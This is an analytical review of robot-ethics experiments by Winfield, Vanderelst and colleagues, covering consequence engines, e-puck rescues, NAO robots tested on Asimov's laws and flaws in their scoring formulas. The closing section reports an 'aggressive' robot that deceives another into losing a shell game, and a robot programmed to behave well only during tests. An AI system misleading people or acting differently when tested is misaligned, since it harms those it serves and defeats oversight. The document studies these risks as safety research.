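The consequence engine began a new run every half second. On that laptop, Stage ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each run. Winfield and colleagues simulated each candidate action for 10 seconds, long enough for the A-robot to travel a metre and the H-robot 70 cm. The engine could therefore test 30 actions per run.

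To look further ahead, the engine must consider fewer actions or decide less often. With a 20-second horizon, it could have considered only 15 actions, or kept all 30 and chosen once a second. With a 2-second horizon, it could have considered 150 actions, but it would not have predicted the H-robot's fall until the H-robot was 14 cm from the edge. The A-robot can drive only 20 cm in 2 seconds, so it would usually have arrived too late.

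A long horizon causes trouble even with unlimited computing power. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, used the same engine to steer an e-puck along a corridor among five others. They point out that if a simulation runs for long enough, almost every action leads to danger, and a robot that avoids all predicted danger will be unable to act. Their engine adjusted its horizon between 7.5 and 15 seconds. It extended the horizon by half for the next round when an action looked safe, but if the action looked dangerous, it cut the horizon by a fifth and simulated that action again.

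Each of the 30 actions in the rescue trials was to drive to a particular point. Winfield and colleagues arranged the points in a 6 by 5 grid over a square metre around the hole and the goal, and some fell inside the hole. Covering the whole arena at the same spacing would have required roughly 100 points. Each round would then have taken more than 1.5 seconds, by which time the H-robot would have moved another 11 cm.

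This timing depends on the robots being simple. Winfield mentions ECCE-Robot, a humanoid modelled closely on human anatomy, whose simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that speed, half a second of computing simulates an eighth of a second of the future, and looking 10 seconds ahead for a single action takes 40 seconds.

### How the e-puck scored a place on the floor

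Each grid point got its score from the potential functions described earlier, one for the goal and a stronger one for a robot in danger. The pull towards the goal depended on the point's distance from the goal. Winfield and colleagues say the A-robot could have managed without the pull towards the H-robot but reacted much faster with it.

The score had no term for getting too close to another robot in normal driving, because the infrared sensors already prevented collisions. The safety and ethics logic then applied the same rule as in the hole example to the simulated danger to every robot.

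Winfield and colleagues don't say how large a penalty they put on points that led into the hole. For the corridor, Blum and colleagues describe a typical penalty of 100 times the highest task score on the grid. That is far more than they needed. Their evaluator labelled each action either safe or dangerous, so a penalty just above the spread in task scores would have been enough.

When no action is safe, the simple labels give every action the same penalty. The penalties then cancel out, and the robot heads for its goal as if there were no danger. The labels also don't distinguish a head-on crash from another robot passing 1 cm inside the safety distance. The graded danger scores in the hole table avoid both problems.

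### The trials that worked

In the first trial, the A-robot drove alone to a goal on the far side of the hole. The researchers chose its start and goal so that heading straight for the goal would have taken it into the hole. With the engine running, it passed close to a corner of the hole and arrived safely in every run.

The second trial added an H-robot heading for the hole. In a typical run, the A-robot had set off towards its goal by 2.4 seconds. At 4 seconds the engine predicted that the H-robot would fall in, and the A-robot turned to intercept it. The two met at 5.6 seconds, and the H-robot's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole. The A-robot had reached its goal by 14.8 seconds. The A-robot rescued the H-robot in every run.

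Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs for either trial, which makes "every run" hard to interpret. Ten successes out of ten would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. They also report no trial in which the A-robot, with its ethical rule switched off, drove beside an H-robot. Such a trial would show how often the A-robot gets in the way by accident. Accident is unlikely to explain the rescues, though, because the A-robot's recorded tracks bend clearly towards the H-robot.

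The A-robot gave up only a little time to make the rescues. Winfield later explained that the collision score of 4 in the hole table stood for ordinary obstacle avoidance in the experiment, with no collision. The trial therefore didn't show what the A-robot would do if a rescue were likely to damage it.

### Two robots heading for the hole

Winfield and colleagues began writing up these results but wanted something more than "we built it and it works just fine", so they added another stand-in, H2. Both H-robots started the same distance from the hole, facing it, while the A-robot kept its old start and goal.

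Over 33 runs, the A-robot saved one H-robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate of saving at least one could plausibly be between about 40 and 75 per cent.

The A-robot's success rate is lower when measured by H-robots instead of runs, since it saved only 22 of the 66. If it had picked one H-robot at the start of each run and rescued it as reliably as in the second trial, it would have saved at least 33.

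The videos showed that the A-robot failed because it started towards one H-robot, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost so much time that it reached neither. In one failed run, the engine had predicted danger for both H-robots by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds the A-robot had missed its chance. In between, the engine made nine or ten new choices, and the A-robot could have driven almost half a metre at full speed.

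### Why the robot dithered

The robot failed in these runs because of how it chose between the two rescues and how often it made that choice. Its prediction was correct, since both H-robots were going to reach the hole, and Winfield and colleagues judged from the videos that it clearly had time to rescue one.

The published rule covers only one human, and the researchers don't explain how to combine the danger to two. Suppose a fall has a danger score of 10 and an interception a score of 4. Adding the scores gives 14 for rescuing either H-robot and 20 for rescuing neither, so the robot should rescue one but has no basis for choosing between H and H2. If the rule counted only the higher score, all three options would score 10, and the robot would have no reason to rescue anyone. Real tests with two people need a rule that specifies how to combine the scores.

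The potential functions may have made the tie worse. The one for the goal was proportional to distance, but Winfield and colleagues don't give a formula for the one that drew the A-robot to a rescue. Suppose it was also proportional to distance and the two H-robots were 100 cm apart. The A-robot's distances to them would add up to 100 cm anywhere on the line between them, so every point on that line would score the same. With squared distances, the halfway point would score 5,000 (50² + 50²) and a point 10 cm from one H-robot would score 8,200 (10² + 90²). Lower scores are better, so the A-robot would drive toward the halfway point and might reach neither H-robot.

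As Winfield and colleagues describe it, the potential at a grid point also doesn't depend on where the A-robot is, so after driving towards H for a second, the A-robot gets no higher score for carrying on. The simulation will eventually break the tie, because once H2 is too far away to save, only the rescue of H still works. But a robot that has been turning back and forth may lose its chances of reaching H and H2 at almost the same moment.

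Because the engine had no memory of its previous choice, a tiny change in the robots' positions could also reverse the decision. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) called the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributed this partly to the constant re-evaluation.

Starting afresh also has a benefit, because frequent updates stop errors from building up as simulated and real movements drift apart. As the A-robot approaches an H-robot, the remaining prediction gets shorter and more accurate. This let the A-robot reliably meet an H-robot that never drove in a perfectly straight line. The engine needs to refresh its predictions often, but it does not have to discard its decision each time.

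### How noise rescued some of the H-robots

Winfield notes that the engine is deterministic, so the same situation with the same timing always produces the same output. The variation between runs had to come from the physical robots, which never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment. A perfectly balanced set-up might have produced the same failure every time.

Sometimes the engine therefore predicted danger for one H-robot first, and the A-robot set off to rescue it before the engine predicted danger for the other. An H-robot covers 3.5 cm in half a second, so starting 3.5 cm nearer the hole is enough to trigger the prediction one round earlier. If the A-robot completed the first rescue quickly, the rest of the run resembled the trial with a single H-robot. In three runs, the A-robot had just enough time to save the second H-robot as well.

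This explanation is plausible, but Winfield and colleagues didn't test it by varying the gap between the two starts. They could have delayed H2 by half a second, then one second, and so on, and checked whether the A-robot saved more H-robots as the delay grew. That would also have shown how long the delay must be before the A-robot stops dithering.

### Breaking the tie and sticking to it

Asimov had already described a remedy in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equally bad outcomes picks one at random and then sticks to its choice. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted the passage.

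Sticking to the choice matters more than making it at random. If the A-robot tossed a coin in every round, it would keep changing direction, since the chance of ten tosses in a row landing the same way is 1 in 512. A single toss at the start would be enough if the robot remembered the result.

With a fixed order, such as always saving the robot on the left, the A-robot needs no memory because it makes the same choice in every round. The order would have to cover near-ties as well as exact ones, since measured positions are rarely identical. The designer could instead score each rescue by how soon the A-robot could complete it. Moving the first few centimetres towards H would then make H the better choice in the next round, and the robot would tend to keep going. But this is also a rule about whom to save, because it favours whoever is nearest.

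Winfield and colleagues left such rules out because they wanted to see how the robot handled a balanced dilemma, and because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom it saves. That is a good reason not to build in a preference for one person over another, but a weaker reason for letting the robot abandon a rescue halfway, since hardly any ethical theory would favour losing both people over saving either one. Leaving out the rule also didn't make the robot neutral, because it let both H-robots reach the hole in 14 of the 33 runs.

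The A-robot could stick to its first decision without anyone having to decide whether H mattered more than H2. The engine checks for danger every half second, so the robot could drop its commitment as soon as it no longer predicted that H would fall, for example because H had turned away from the hole by itself. This counters their other objection, that sticking to the first decision would be just as bad as dithering.

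### How good the predictions were

The 2014 trials didn't measure prediction error separately, but Blum and colleagues later did, using the same kind of robot. They recorded six e-pucks for 489 seconds and compared the tracks with the simulator's predictions. They attributed most of the error to the motion-capture system, whose coordinates were misaligned with the arena by about 3 degrees. Over a metre of driving, 3 degrees amounts to about 5 cm, so even a good simulator will send the robot to slightly the wrong place if its starting data are skewed.

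The corridor experiment by Blum and colleagues shows how much such errors matter. An e-puck that relied only on its infrared sensors spent about 25 per cent of its time with another robot closer than 22 cm. With the consequence engine, the figure fell to about 2 per cent over 54 runs, though the robot travelled further and took about 60 per cent longer to arrive. When they repeated the experiment entirely in simulation, the figure with the engine was about 0.3 per cent. They attribute the difference to the gap between simulated and real robots. Winfield later wrote that the likelihood of such close encounters fell to zero, which overstates the result for the physical robots.

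A more basic error appears when the other party reacts, because the engine predicts that others will continue in a straight line unless they meet an obstacle. Winfield describes a test in which two e-pucks with consequence engines drove towards each other. In four of five runs they passed smoothly. In the other, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned the same way at the same moment and got in each other's way, like two strangers on a pavement, before getting past. A person who sees a robot coming will also react to it, so a straight-line model predicts the path of someone absorbed in their phone better than that of someone watching where they are going.

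### What the arena did for the robot

The motion-capture system gave the A-robot every robot's position with hardly any measurement noise, and the A-robot never had to find the hole or recognise the H-robot. Blum and colleagues consider it difficult to estimate other robots' positions from a camera, and a robot that did this on board would have to split its computing power between vision and simulation. If vision took half, the robot could simulate 15 actions instead of 30.

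The researchers also programmed the world into the simulator in advance, and they acknowledge that the A-robot couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings. If someone had moved the hole half a metre without updating the program, the A-robot would have guarded the old location. The trials therefore couldn't test Vanderelst and Winfield's main argument for simulation, that designers need not list every hazard beforehand, because the researchers had already programmed in the only hazard.

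The H-robot was also easy to rescue. It was the same kind of machine as the A-robot but slower, and it turned away whenever something blocked its path. A person walks at about 1.4 metres a second and could cross the length of the arena in about three rounds of the engine. She might also step round the robot and keep walking towards the hole. The A-robot would then have to predict that blocking her path wouldn't work, and it had no other way to stop her.

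## Humanoid robots tested on Asimov's Three Laws

The e-pucks could not take orders, so the trials with them left out Asimov's Second Law. Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, called them great robots but not ideal for studying how robots and people interact. The Bristol group next used the NAO, a small humanoid made by Aldebaran that can walk, talk and recognise spoken sentences. The NAOs had almost nothing in common with the e-pucks, so Vanderelst rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch.

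Vanderelst and Winfield described the NAO experiments in a 2016 preprint and a journal article, published online in May 2017 as part of a 2018 volume. By their count, only the Andersons and their own e-puck project had previously put ethical rules into physical robots. In four experiments, a NAO kept itself out of danger, walked into danger when ordered to, rescued another robot, and stopped following an order so that it could make a rescue. It did what the laws require in every run they plotted. But the preprint and the article give different scoring formulas, and the article's formula, taken literally, would not have produced the fourth result.

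### Two tables and a spoken order

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 m and held two small tables, A and B, marking the robots' possible destinations. The researchers labelled one of them dangerous in the software, but it posed no physical danger. The A-robot was a blue NAO and the H-robot was a red one. Both wore clip-on helmets with reflective beads, which four overhead cameras tracked 30 times a second. A desktop computer controlled the robots over wifi.

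Each robot could start a trial with a table as its goal. The H-robot could then tell the A-robot aloud to go to location A or location B. If the A-robot's speech recogniser recognised the sentence, the named table replaced any goal the A-robot already had. Both robots then set off with their heads turned towards their goals. Each stopped if it came within half a metre of the other robot or of its goal.

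The H-robot walked at up to 3 cm a second and the A-robot at up to 8. Vanderelst and Winfield deliberately slowed the H-robot to give the A-robot more room to intercept it. The Ethical Layer ran about once a second, half as often as the e-puck's engine, but the H-robot covered at most about 3 cm between runs. In the 67 seconds the H-robot would need to reach a dangerous table 2 m away, the A-robot could walk 5.3 m, which is more than the diagonal of the arena. These experiments therefore mostly test the A-robot's scoring and hardly test its speed.

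### Five places to go

The A-robot first works out where the H-robot is going. It measures the angle between the H-robot's gaze and the direction of each table, and assumes that the H-robot is walking to the table with the smaller angle. The A-robot's candidate goals are the two tables and three evenly spaced points on the straight line from the H-robot to that table. If the H-robot is standing still, the two tables are the only candidates.

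Five candidates is far fewer than the e-puck's 30. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) defend a short list by citing a model of human reasoning by Donoso, Collins and Koechlin, which fitted the evidence best when it assumed people weigh no more than two or three strategies at once. That gives some support, but the short list works here because the designers already knew that a rescue means standing in the H-robot's path, and they put three such positions on the list. The e-puck had to find a useful position on a general grid.

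For each candidate, the layer simulates both robots walking in straight lines at their estimated speeds. If their paths come within half a metre of each other, it predicts that both will stop there. Otherwise, it predicts that each reaches its destination. The article adds a timing check that drops any candidate the A-robot could not reach before the H-robot did. In one illustrated moment from the rescue experiment, the check removed the point closest to the H-robot and left four.

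The preprint gives 5 cm a second as the speed below which the H-robot counted as standing still. That can't be right, because the H-robot never walked faster than 3 cm a second, so the A-robot would never have considered blocking anyone. The article gives 0.5 cm a second, so the preprint's figure is presumably a misprint.

### How distance becomes safety

The layer turns the predicted final positions into safety scores using an S-shaped curve:

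safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(x − 0.25)))

Here x is a robot's distance in metres from the dangerous table. The score is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm, 0.92 at 50 cm and practically 1 beyond a metre. The layer calculates separate scores for the A-robot and the H-robot, and classes the H-robot as in danger if its score is 0.75 or less, which means it is within 36 cm of the table.

Vanderelst and Winfield chose the 10 and the 0.25 arbitrarily, and report that other values give qualitatively similar results. But the values affect the size of the danger zone. Replacing the 10 with a 5 makes the curve gentler and moves the edge of the zone out from 36 to 47 cm. For a real hazard, somebody would have to measure how far the danger reaches.

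By this measure, neither robot was likely to come to harm in the arena, because both stopped half a metre short of a table, which counts as a safe distance. The simulation left out this stop and sent the H-robot all the way to the table, so the A-robot was rescuing it from something that the H-robot's own program would have prevented. This mistake hardly matters when the hazard is pretend, but a factory robot that made it would keep stepping in front of people who were about to stop anyway.

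### The preprint's rule in four experiments

In the preprint, the layer adds the two safety scores if nobody has given an order and the H-robot is not in danger. Otherwise, it uses only the H-robot's safety score. The layer sends the A-robot to the candidate with the highest total only if that total exceeds the lowest by more than the override threshold of 0.2.

The table applies this rule to the four experiments, counting anywhere well away from the danger as 1.

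| Experiment | Dangerous table | A-robot's goal | Score for carrying on | Best score | Difference | What the A-robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | B | B | 1.08 | 2.00 | 0.92 | Goes to A |
| 2. Obedience | B | B, by order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Goes to B |
| 3. Rescue | A | B | 0.08 | 2.00 | 1.92 | Blocks the H-robot, then goes to B |
| 4. Rescue against an order | A | B, by order | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 | Blocks the H-robot, then goes to B |

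In the first experiment, the H-robot stands still and says nothing while the A-robot sets off for the dangerous table, B. The H-robot is safe whichever table the A-robot goes to, so the choice depends on the A-robot's own safety. Its safety value is 0.08 for table B and 1 for table A, so the layer changes its goal to A.

The only change in the second experiment is that the H-robot orders the A-robot to go to B. The order removes the A-robot's safety from the total, leaving only the safety of the H-robot, which stays where it is. The two tables therefore have equal totals, and the A-robot walks to B.

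In the third test, the H-robot heads for the dangerous table, and the A-robot can save it only by approaching the table itself. Vanderelst and Winfield report that the A-robot came closer to the danger than the robot it stopped. If the A-robot stood half a metre from the table, its own safety would fall from 1 to 0.92 and the total to 1.92. Letting the H-robot reach the table scores only 0.08.

The fourth test repeats the third but adds an order for the A-robot to go to B, the safe table. Because there is an order, the total counts only the H-robot's safety, and blocking still scores highest, by 0.92. Once the H-robot has stopped, the only remaining candidates are the two tables, which score equally, so the layer no longer interferes and the A-robot carries out the order.

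The researchers also ran a version of the fourth experiment with the danger moved to B. The H-robot walked to a safe table, and the A-robot went straight to the dangerous one, as ordered. This was a useful check because a robot that blocked anyone walking, regardless of the danger, would have passed the original experiment but failed this one.

### Obedience without a score

The preprint's formula doesn't reward the A-robot for obeying orders. In the second experiment, the robot obeys because the speech program has already changed its goal and the Ethical Layer detects no difference large enough to change it back. The experiment shows that the layer allows the robot to follow an order, but not that the layer would make it do so.

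An order also disables more of the Third Law than Asimov's wording does. Under his wording, a robot stops protecting itself only where that would conflict with an order or with someone's safety. Suppose the H-robot orders the A-robot to go to the safe table, but a software fault sends the A-robot towards the dangerous one. Turning back would both obey the order and protect the A-robot. But because an order is in force, the layer evaluates only the H-robot's safety, which is the same either way, and lets the A-robot continue.

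When there is no order, the layer can interfere too much because it compares the best candidate with the worst one, even if the robot was planning to do neither. Suppose table B is dangerous and the A-robot is walking to a charger in a safe corner. Table A scores 2.00 and table B scores 1.08. The difference is over 0.2, so the layer sends the robot to table A, and the robot would never charge. This couldn't happen in the experiments, where the A-robot's goal was always one of the tables, but it would happen as soon as the robot had a job anywhere else. Neither version of the score includes any value for the task. Comparing the best candidate with the robot's current goal would solve most of the problem.

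Even for rescues, the rule also gives the H-robot only partial priority. It always ranks an outcome where the H-robot is safe above one where it is in danger, because an outcome scores more than 0.75 exactly when the H-robot is safe. Among safe outcomes, however, it uses a weighted sum in which the A-robot counts as much as the H-robot. Suppose the A-robot can stop the H-robot 40 cm from the danger while standing to one side, 64 cm from the danger, for a total of 0.82 + 0.98 = 1.80. Or it can stop the H-robot 80 cm away by standing in between, only 30 cm from the danger, for a total of 1.00 + 0.62 = 1.62. The A-robot chooses the first option, which is safer for itself but less safe for the H-robot.

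If the H-robot has given the A-robot any order, even an unrelated one, the A-robot ignores its own safety and chooses the second option.

### The journal article's rule

In the article, Vanderelst and Winfield add obedience to the score. An action gets +1 for following an order, −1 for disregarding it and 0 if there is no order. When the H-robot would be in danger, the score is still only the H-robot's safety. When the H-robot would be safe, meaning outside the danger zone, the score combines the A-robot's own safety with the value for obedience, and the H-robot's distance from the danger no longer matters.

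In the second experiment, the score itself is now higher for the dangerous table, because the step from disobeying to obeying adds more than 0.92, the most that the A-robot's safety can vary. Obedience changes in whole steps, as it must for a single number to reproduce a priority rule. The robot with the software fault would also turn round, because the layer would now give a higher score to going where it was told.

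However, the new formula weakens the First Law. Suppose the A-robot can save the H-robot only by standing at the dangerous table, so that the H-robot halts half a metre away. Under the preprint's rule, this rescue scores 0.92 + 0.08 = 1.00, while letting the H-robot arrive scores 0.08. In the article, with no order in force, a successful rescue can't score more than the A-robot's own safety, which here is 0.08, so saving the H-robot scores no higher than letting it arrive.

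A rescue that disobeys an order does even worse. Disobedience lowers the A-robot's score by at least 0.75, so the rescue can't score more than 0.25, even if the A-robot stays completely safe. Obeying the order and letting the H-robot walk all the way into danger scores 0.08. The rescue can therefore lead by at most 0.17, but according to the article, the layer intervenes only when the lead is at least 0.2. On these numbers, the A-robot in the fourth experiment should have ignored the H-robot and gone to table B.

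Vanderelst and Winfield report that the robot completed a rescue and then went to B, which doesn't match the printed formula. The program may not have counted the rescue as disobedience, since the robot carried out the order afterwards, or the formula may differ from the code in some other way. They deposited their code and data in the public archive Zenodo, so anyone who wants to reuse the formula can check it against the program first.

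The override threshold also changed. The best candidate must now beat the next best by 0.2, whereas the preprint compared it with the worst. Read literally, this would prevent many rescues. If the A-robot could block the H-robot equally well from two points on its path, neither would beat the other by 0.2, and the A-robot would carry on with its task. The researchers call the margin hysteresis, a built-in resistance to switching, and say it keeps noise in the scores from causing needless changes of goal. They may have meant that a new goal must beat the current one by 0.2. That would be a sensible rule, and it would also avoid overriding the robot with the charger if its charger were on the list. But it wouldn't trigger a switch in the fourth experiment, where the lead over the current goal is the 0.17 just calculated.

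### Three penalties that aren't in the formulas

Neither the preprint's formula nor the article's contains the three graded penalties that Nallur describes. The preprint has no penalties for breaking laws and no negative scores, while the article has one negative value, for disobedience. In both, the order of the laws depends largely on a danger threshold that determines which terms count. Nallur also writes that the consequence engine specified only what the robot should not do, which fits the early veto designs better than the NAO.

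The four experiments don't distinguish between the two kinds of scoring. If the penalties for breaking the First, Second and Third Laws were 4, 3 and 2, the robot would pass all four. It would avoid the dangerous table when left to itself, because going there carries a penalty of 2. It would go there under orders, because 3 is more than 2. It would rescue the H-robot at some risk to itself, because 4 is more than 2, and it would disobey an order if the rescue required it, because 4 is more than 3.

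The difference appears when a rescue breaks both of the lower laws. If the A-robot has to disobey an order and also stand in the danger zone, the rescue carries a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5, while abandoning the H-robot carries a penalty of 4, so the robot with three penalties does not attempt the rescue. Under the preprint's rule it does, because the H-robot's safety takes priority over both the order and the A-robot's own safety. A fifth experiment could test this by ordering the A-robot to go elsewhere and leaving it only one place to block the H-robot from, right beside the danger.

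### What twenty runs can support

Vanderelst and Winfield plot five trials of each of four experiments, and the A-robot behaved as the laws require in all twenty. Five successes in five trials are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 45 per cent. Pooling all twenty trials lowers that limit to about 14 per cent, but treats four different tasks as one.

The design of the experiments is better evidence than the number of runs. The first and second experiments differ only in whether the H-robot gives an order, as do the third and fourth. The researchers used the same code throughout and changed only the goals and the position of the danger. When the A-robot goes to table A without an order and to table B with one, the order is almost certainly the reason for the change.

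However, the experimenters never moved the tables, and the robots started each trial from preset positions. The repeated trials show that noise in walking and tracking didn't disrupt the robots' behaviour in one layout. They provide little evidence about other layouts, such as one where the A-robot starts behind the H-robot and has to overtake it, or one where it can only just get there in time. The article claims success only in simple test scenarios.

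### Saving the slower one

In further runs for the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield added a second H-robot. One H-robot walked to table A and the other to table B, and both tables were dangerous. When one H-robot was as fast as the A-robot and the other was slower, the A-robot went to save the slower one, whichever table that one was heading for. This was the opposite of what Vanderelst and Winfield thought would be reasonable, which was to save whoever was closest to danger first and then try to save the other.

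This was unexpected, but the scoring explains it. The layer adds the safety scores of the two H-robots and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the A-robot can stop the fast one only 40 cm from the danger, but can stop the slow one a metre away. Saving the fast one gives 0.82 + 0.08 = 0.90, and saving the slow one gives 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08. Saving the H-robot with more time to spare scores higher because that robot ends up further from the danger. The layer cannot score a plan to save the fast one first and then the slow one, because each candidate action is a single destination.

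In ten more runs, the researchers set both H-robots to the same speed. Small random differences remained, and the A-robot still tried to save whichever was slower. In three of five trials that Winfield later showed, the A-robot dithered as the e-puck had, starting towards one H-robot and then turning to the other.

Adding the scores may have caused a second problem. The preprint defines danger as a human safety score of 0.75 or less, and with two H-robots that score is the sum of their individual scores. If one is safe and the other is standing at a dangerous table, the sum is 1.08. Under the rule as described, neither would count as in danger, and the A-robot would start considering its own safety again. That would give it another reason to prefer the easier rescue. Testing each H-robot's score against the threshold separately would avoid this, and might be the first change to make in a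 version for more than one person.

### A robot in place of a person

The H-robot's goal was unusually easy to infer, because its program turned its head towards the goal and there were only two possible goals, both known to the A-robot. A person crossing a room may be looking at her phone, or at a friend by the window. The method would still assign her to one of the two tables, because it picks the table closest to her direction of gaze, even when she is looking far away from both. If she is looking 80 degrees away from table A and 100 degrees away from table B, the robot predicts that she is going to A.

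The H-robot also stopped when the A-robot got in its way. Vanderelst and Winfield treat the danger as over at that point, and the A-robot then left for table B. But a person who is blocked for a moment will usually walk on once the path is clear, and the A-robot would then have to come back from further away to block her again.

Winfield mentions some experiments in which the ethical robot (the A-robot) called out "danger!" before it intervened. If the other robot (the H-robot) answered that it had understood, the A-robot reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and let it walk on. Warning an adult and then letting her decide is better than blocking her path, but it departs from the First Law, which makes no exception for people who know what they are doing. It also relies on a sincere answer, and people often say they have understood something to be left alone.

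Vanderelst and Winfield hope that narrow models of people will be enough. As support, they cite a robotic shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer, and RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her out of bed. But neither robot has to predict whether somebody is about to walk into something dangerous.

The danger was also specified in advance, as it was for the e-puck. A care robot would have to recognise hazards such as a wet floor or a hot pan by itself before it could use the safety curve.

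Winfield, a member of the original group, later worked with Bremner, Dennis and colleagues on *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, which replaced the numerical evaluation with logical rules and again tested the result on real robots. The rescue has also been re-created on a computer in a two-dimensional grid world. No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the four experiments with physical robots, or a version with a human participant.

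A test with a person would need a harmless stand-in for the hazard, perhaps a mat that sets off a buzzer, and a faster robot. A person walks the length of the arena in about two seconds, and the A-robot would move about 17 cm in that time.

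## What happened when the robot's scoring was changed

In a 2014 BBC radio interview about ethical robots, Justin Webb asked Winfield whether someone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Winfield recalls that the answer was obviously yes, but that he hadn't realised how easy it would be. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield gave the two NAO robots from the Three Laws experiments a new game and tried three evaluation functions without changing the rest of the code. The A-robot helped the H-robot with one function, took the prize for itself with another, and steered the H-robot into losing with the third.

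### A shell game with two buttons

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, shuffles them and takes bets on where the ball is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player whose robot assistant has X-ray vision and can see the ball. In their laboratory version, two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one for a win and one for a loss, and a robot pressed a button by walking onto it. At the start of each trial, the A-robot's program received the location of the winning button. The H-robot, whose program did not have this information, set off for whichever button the experimenters had picked.

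About once a second, the A-robot's Ethical Layer compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and staying put while pointing at either one. The layer used the earlier method to predict where both robots would end up, but inferred the H-robot's goal from its direction of travel instead of its gaze. It also assumed that the H-robot would always abandon its own choice and go wherever the A-robot pointed, which the H-robot was programmed to do.

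The scores came from the same S-shaped curve as in the Three Laws experiments, with the losing button in place of the dangerous table. A robot on the losing button scored 0.08, and a robot more than a metre away scored practically 1. The helpful version of the A-robot counted only the H-robot's score, and the competitive version counted only the A-robot's own. The aggressive version favoured whichever action left the H-robot worst off.

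| Version of the A-robot | H-robot heads for the winning button | H-robot heads for the losing button |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | A-robot does nothing, and the H-robot wins | A-robot points at the winning button, and the H-robot switches and wins |
| Competitive | A-robot takes the winning button and blocks the H-robot | A-robot takes the winning button, and the H-robot loses |
| Aggressive | A-robot points at the losing button, and the H-robot switches and loses | A-robot does nothing, and the H-robot loses |

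Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each of the six combinations and give no success rates. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63 per cent. The small number of runs matters little here, though, because readers can work out most of the choices from the formula, and the researchers themselves call the result "hardly surprising".

"Aggressive" describes only the robot's behavior. Vanderelst and Winfield think true malice probably exists only in humans and the great apes. In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield had called even the well-behaved robot an "ethical zombie" because it acts ethically only as its programmers intended.

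### What the scores rewarded

Suppose the H-robot is heading for the losing button and the A-robot is the helpful version. Doing nothing scores 0.08, walking over to block the H-robot half a metre short of the button scores 0.92, and pointing at the winning button scores almost 1, so the A-robot points.

If the H-robot is already heading for the winning button, doing nothing and pointing at that button have the same score. The A-robot stood still in this case, although the published formula doesn't favour standing still. Presumably the program settled ties in favour of doing nothing. The override threshold can't explain the A-robot's behaviour, because the layer compared the best action with the worst, and the possible actions always included pointing at the losing button. The difference in score was therefore always about 0.92, far above the threshold of 0.2.

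The competitive version's score is odder because it measures the A-robot's distance from the losing button and gives no credit for pressing the winning one. The A-robot walked to the winning button only because none of its other actions would have taken it further from the losing one. If it had started further from the losing button than the winning button was, it would have stayed where it was and not won.

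To help the H-robot in this game, the A-robot must know where the winning button is and predict where the H-robot is going and how it will respond to pointing. It needs the same information to mislead the H-robot. Vanderelst and Winfield expect this overlap to grow, because a robot that helps people well will need some model of their weaknesses, preferences and emotions, and someone could use that model against them.

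In these trials, the helpful and harmful versions of the robot differed only in their scoring, but false information could also have made the robot cause harm. If the experimenters had told the helpful version that the losing button was the winning one, it would have pointed the H-robot towards a loss without any change to its scoring code.

The aggressive version also depended on a very trusting victim, since a person who lost several rounds on the robot's advice would stop following it. A robot that misled her only occasionally would be harder to catch, and Vanderelst and Winfield expect a dishonest manufacturer to choose a much subtler method than the one they demonstrated.

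### Mistakes, settings and attacks

Nallur argues that the Three Laws robot's utility functions make its ethics "extremely fragile", because even a typo that the computer accepts as valid code could completely reverse the robot's priorities. The shell game supports this, since a single line of code separates the three versions. But Vanderelst and Winfield chose their changes deliberately, so we can't infer from the experiment how often an accidental change would have the same effect.

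A complete reversal is also the easiest error to find, because a robot that sends everyone to the losing button will fail its first test. Smaller errors can go unnoticed for much longer. In the earlier example with separate tiers for injury and property, the task was worth 10, property damage had a weight of 101, and injury needed a weight above 1,110. Suppose the designer chose 1,111 and somebody typed 111. An injury of 0.1 would still carry a penalty of 11.1, which is more than the task is worth, so the robot would pass any test that required choosing between a delivery and avoiding an injury of at least that size. But it would accept an injury of 0.9, with a penalty of 99.9, to avoid destroying property, with a penalty of 101. Testers would discover this only if they put a person and some property at risk in the same trial.

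Small mistakes can also break other ways of coding a rule. A hard constraint with its condition reversed would forbid safe actions and permit dangerous ones. However, if each hazard has its own constraint, a mistake in one affects only that hazard, whereas a mistake in the last line of a utility calculation affects every choice the robot makes. Nallur sees no alternative to careful, expensive experiments for checking such robots, though proofs about the decision code can catch some of the same errors.

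A robot can also misbehave because of its settings, even if its code has no errors. Vanderelst and Winfield worry that a user or support engineer might accidentally or deliberately move the robot outside an "ethical envelope". They propose that robots have no adjustable ethics settings.

A complete ban on changing the robot's settings would make it harder to suit the robot to the person it looks after. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen argues that care robots should adapt to a patient's values within predetermined limits. A patient might then choose how often the robot reminds her about her medicine, but she couldn't set it to ignore somebody lying on the floor. This seems better than a ban, since patients differ in how much reminding they will put up with, and the designer can still fix the settings that matter most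 for safety.

Deliberate misuse can start with the manufacturer. Vanderelst and Winfield cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. They see no technical defence against a manufacturer that wants to exploit its customers. The only deterrents they see are the fear of being caught and some pressure from standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. The case also shows a limit of testing, because a robot could likewise be programmed to behave well only during tests.

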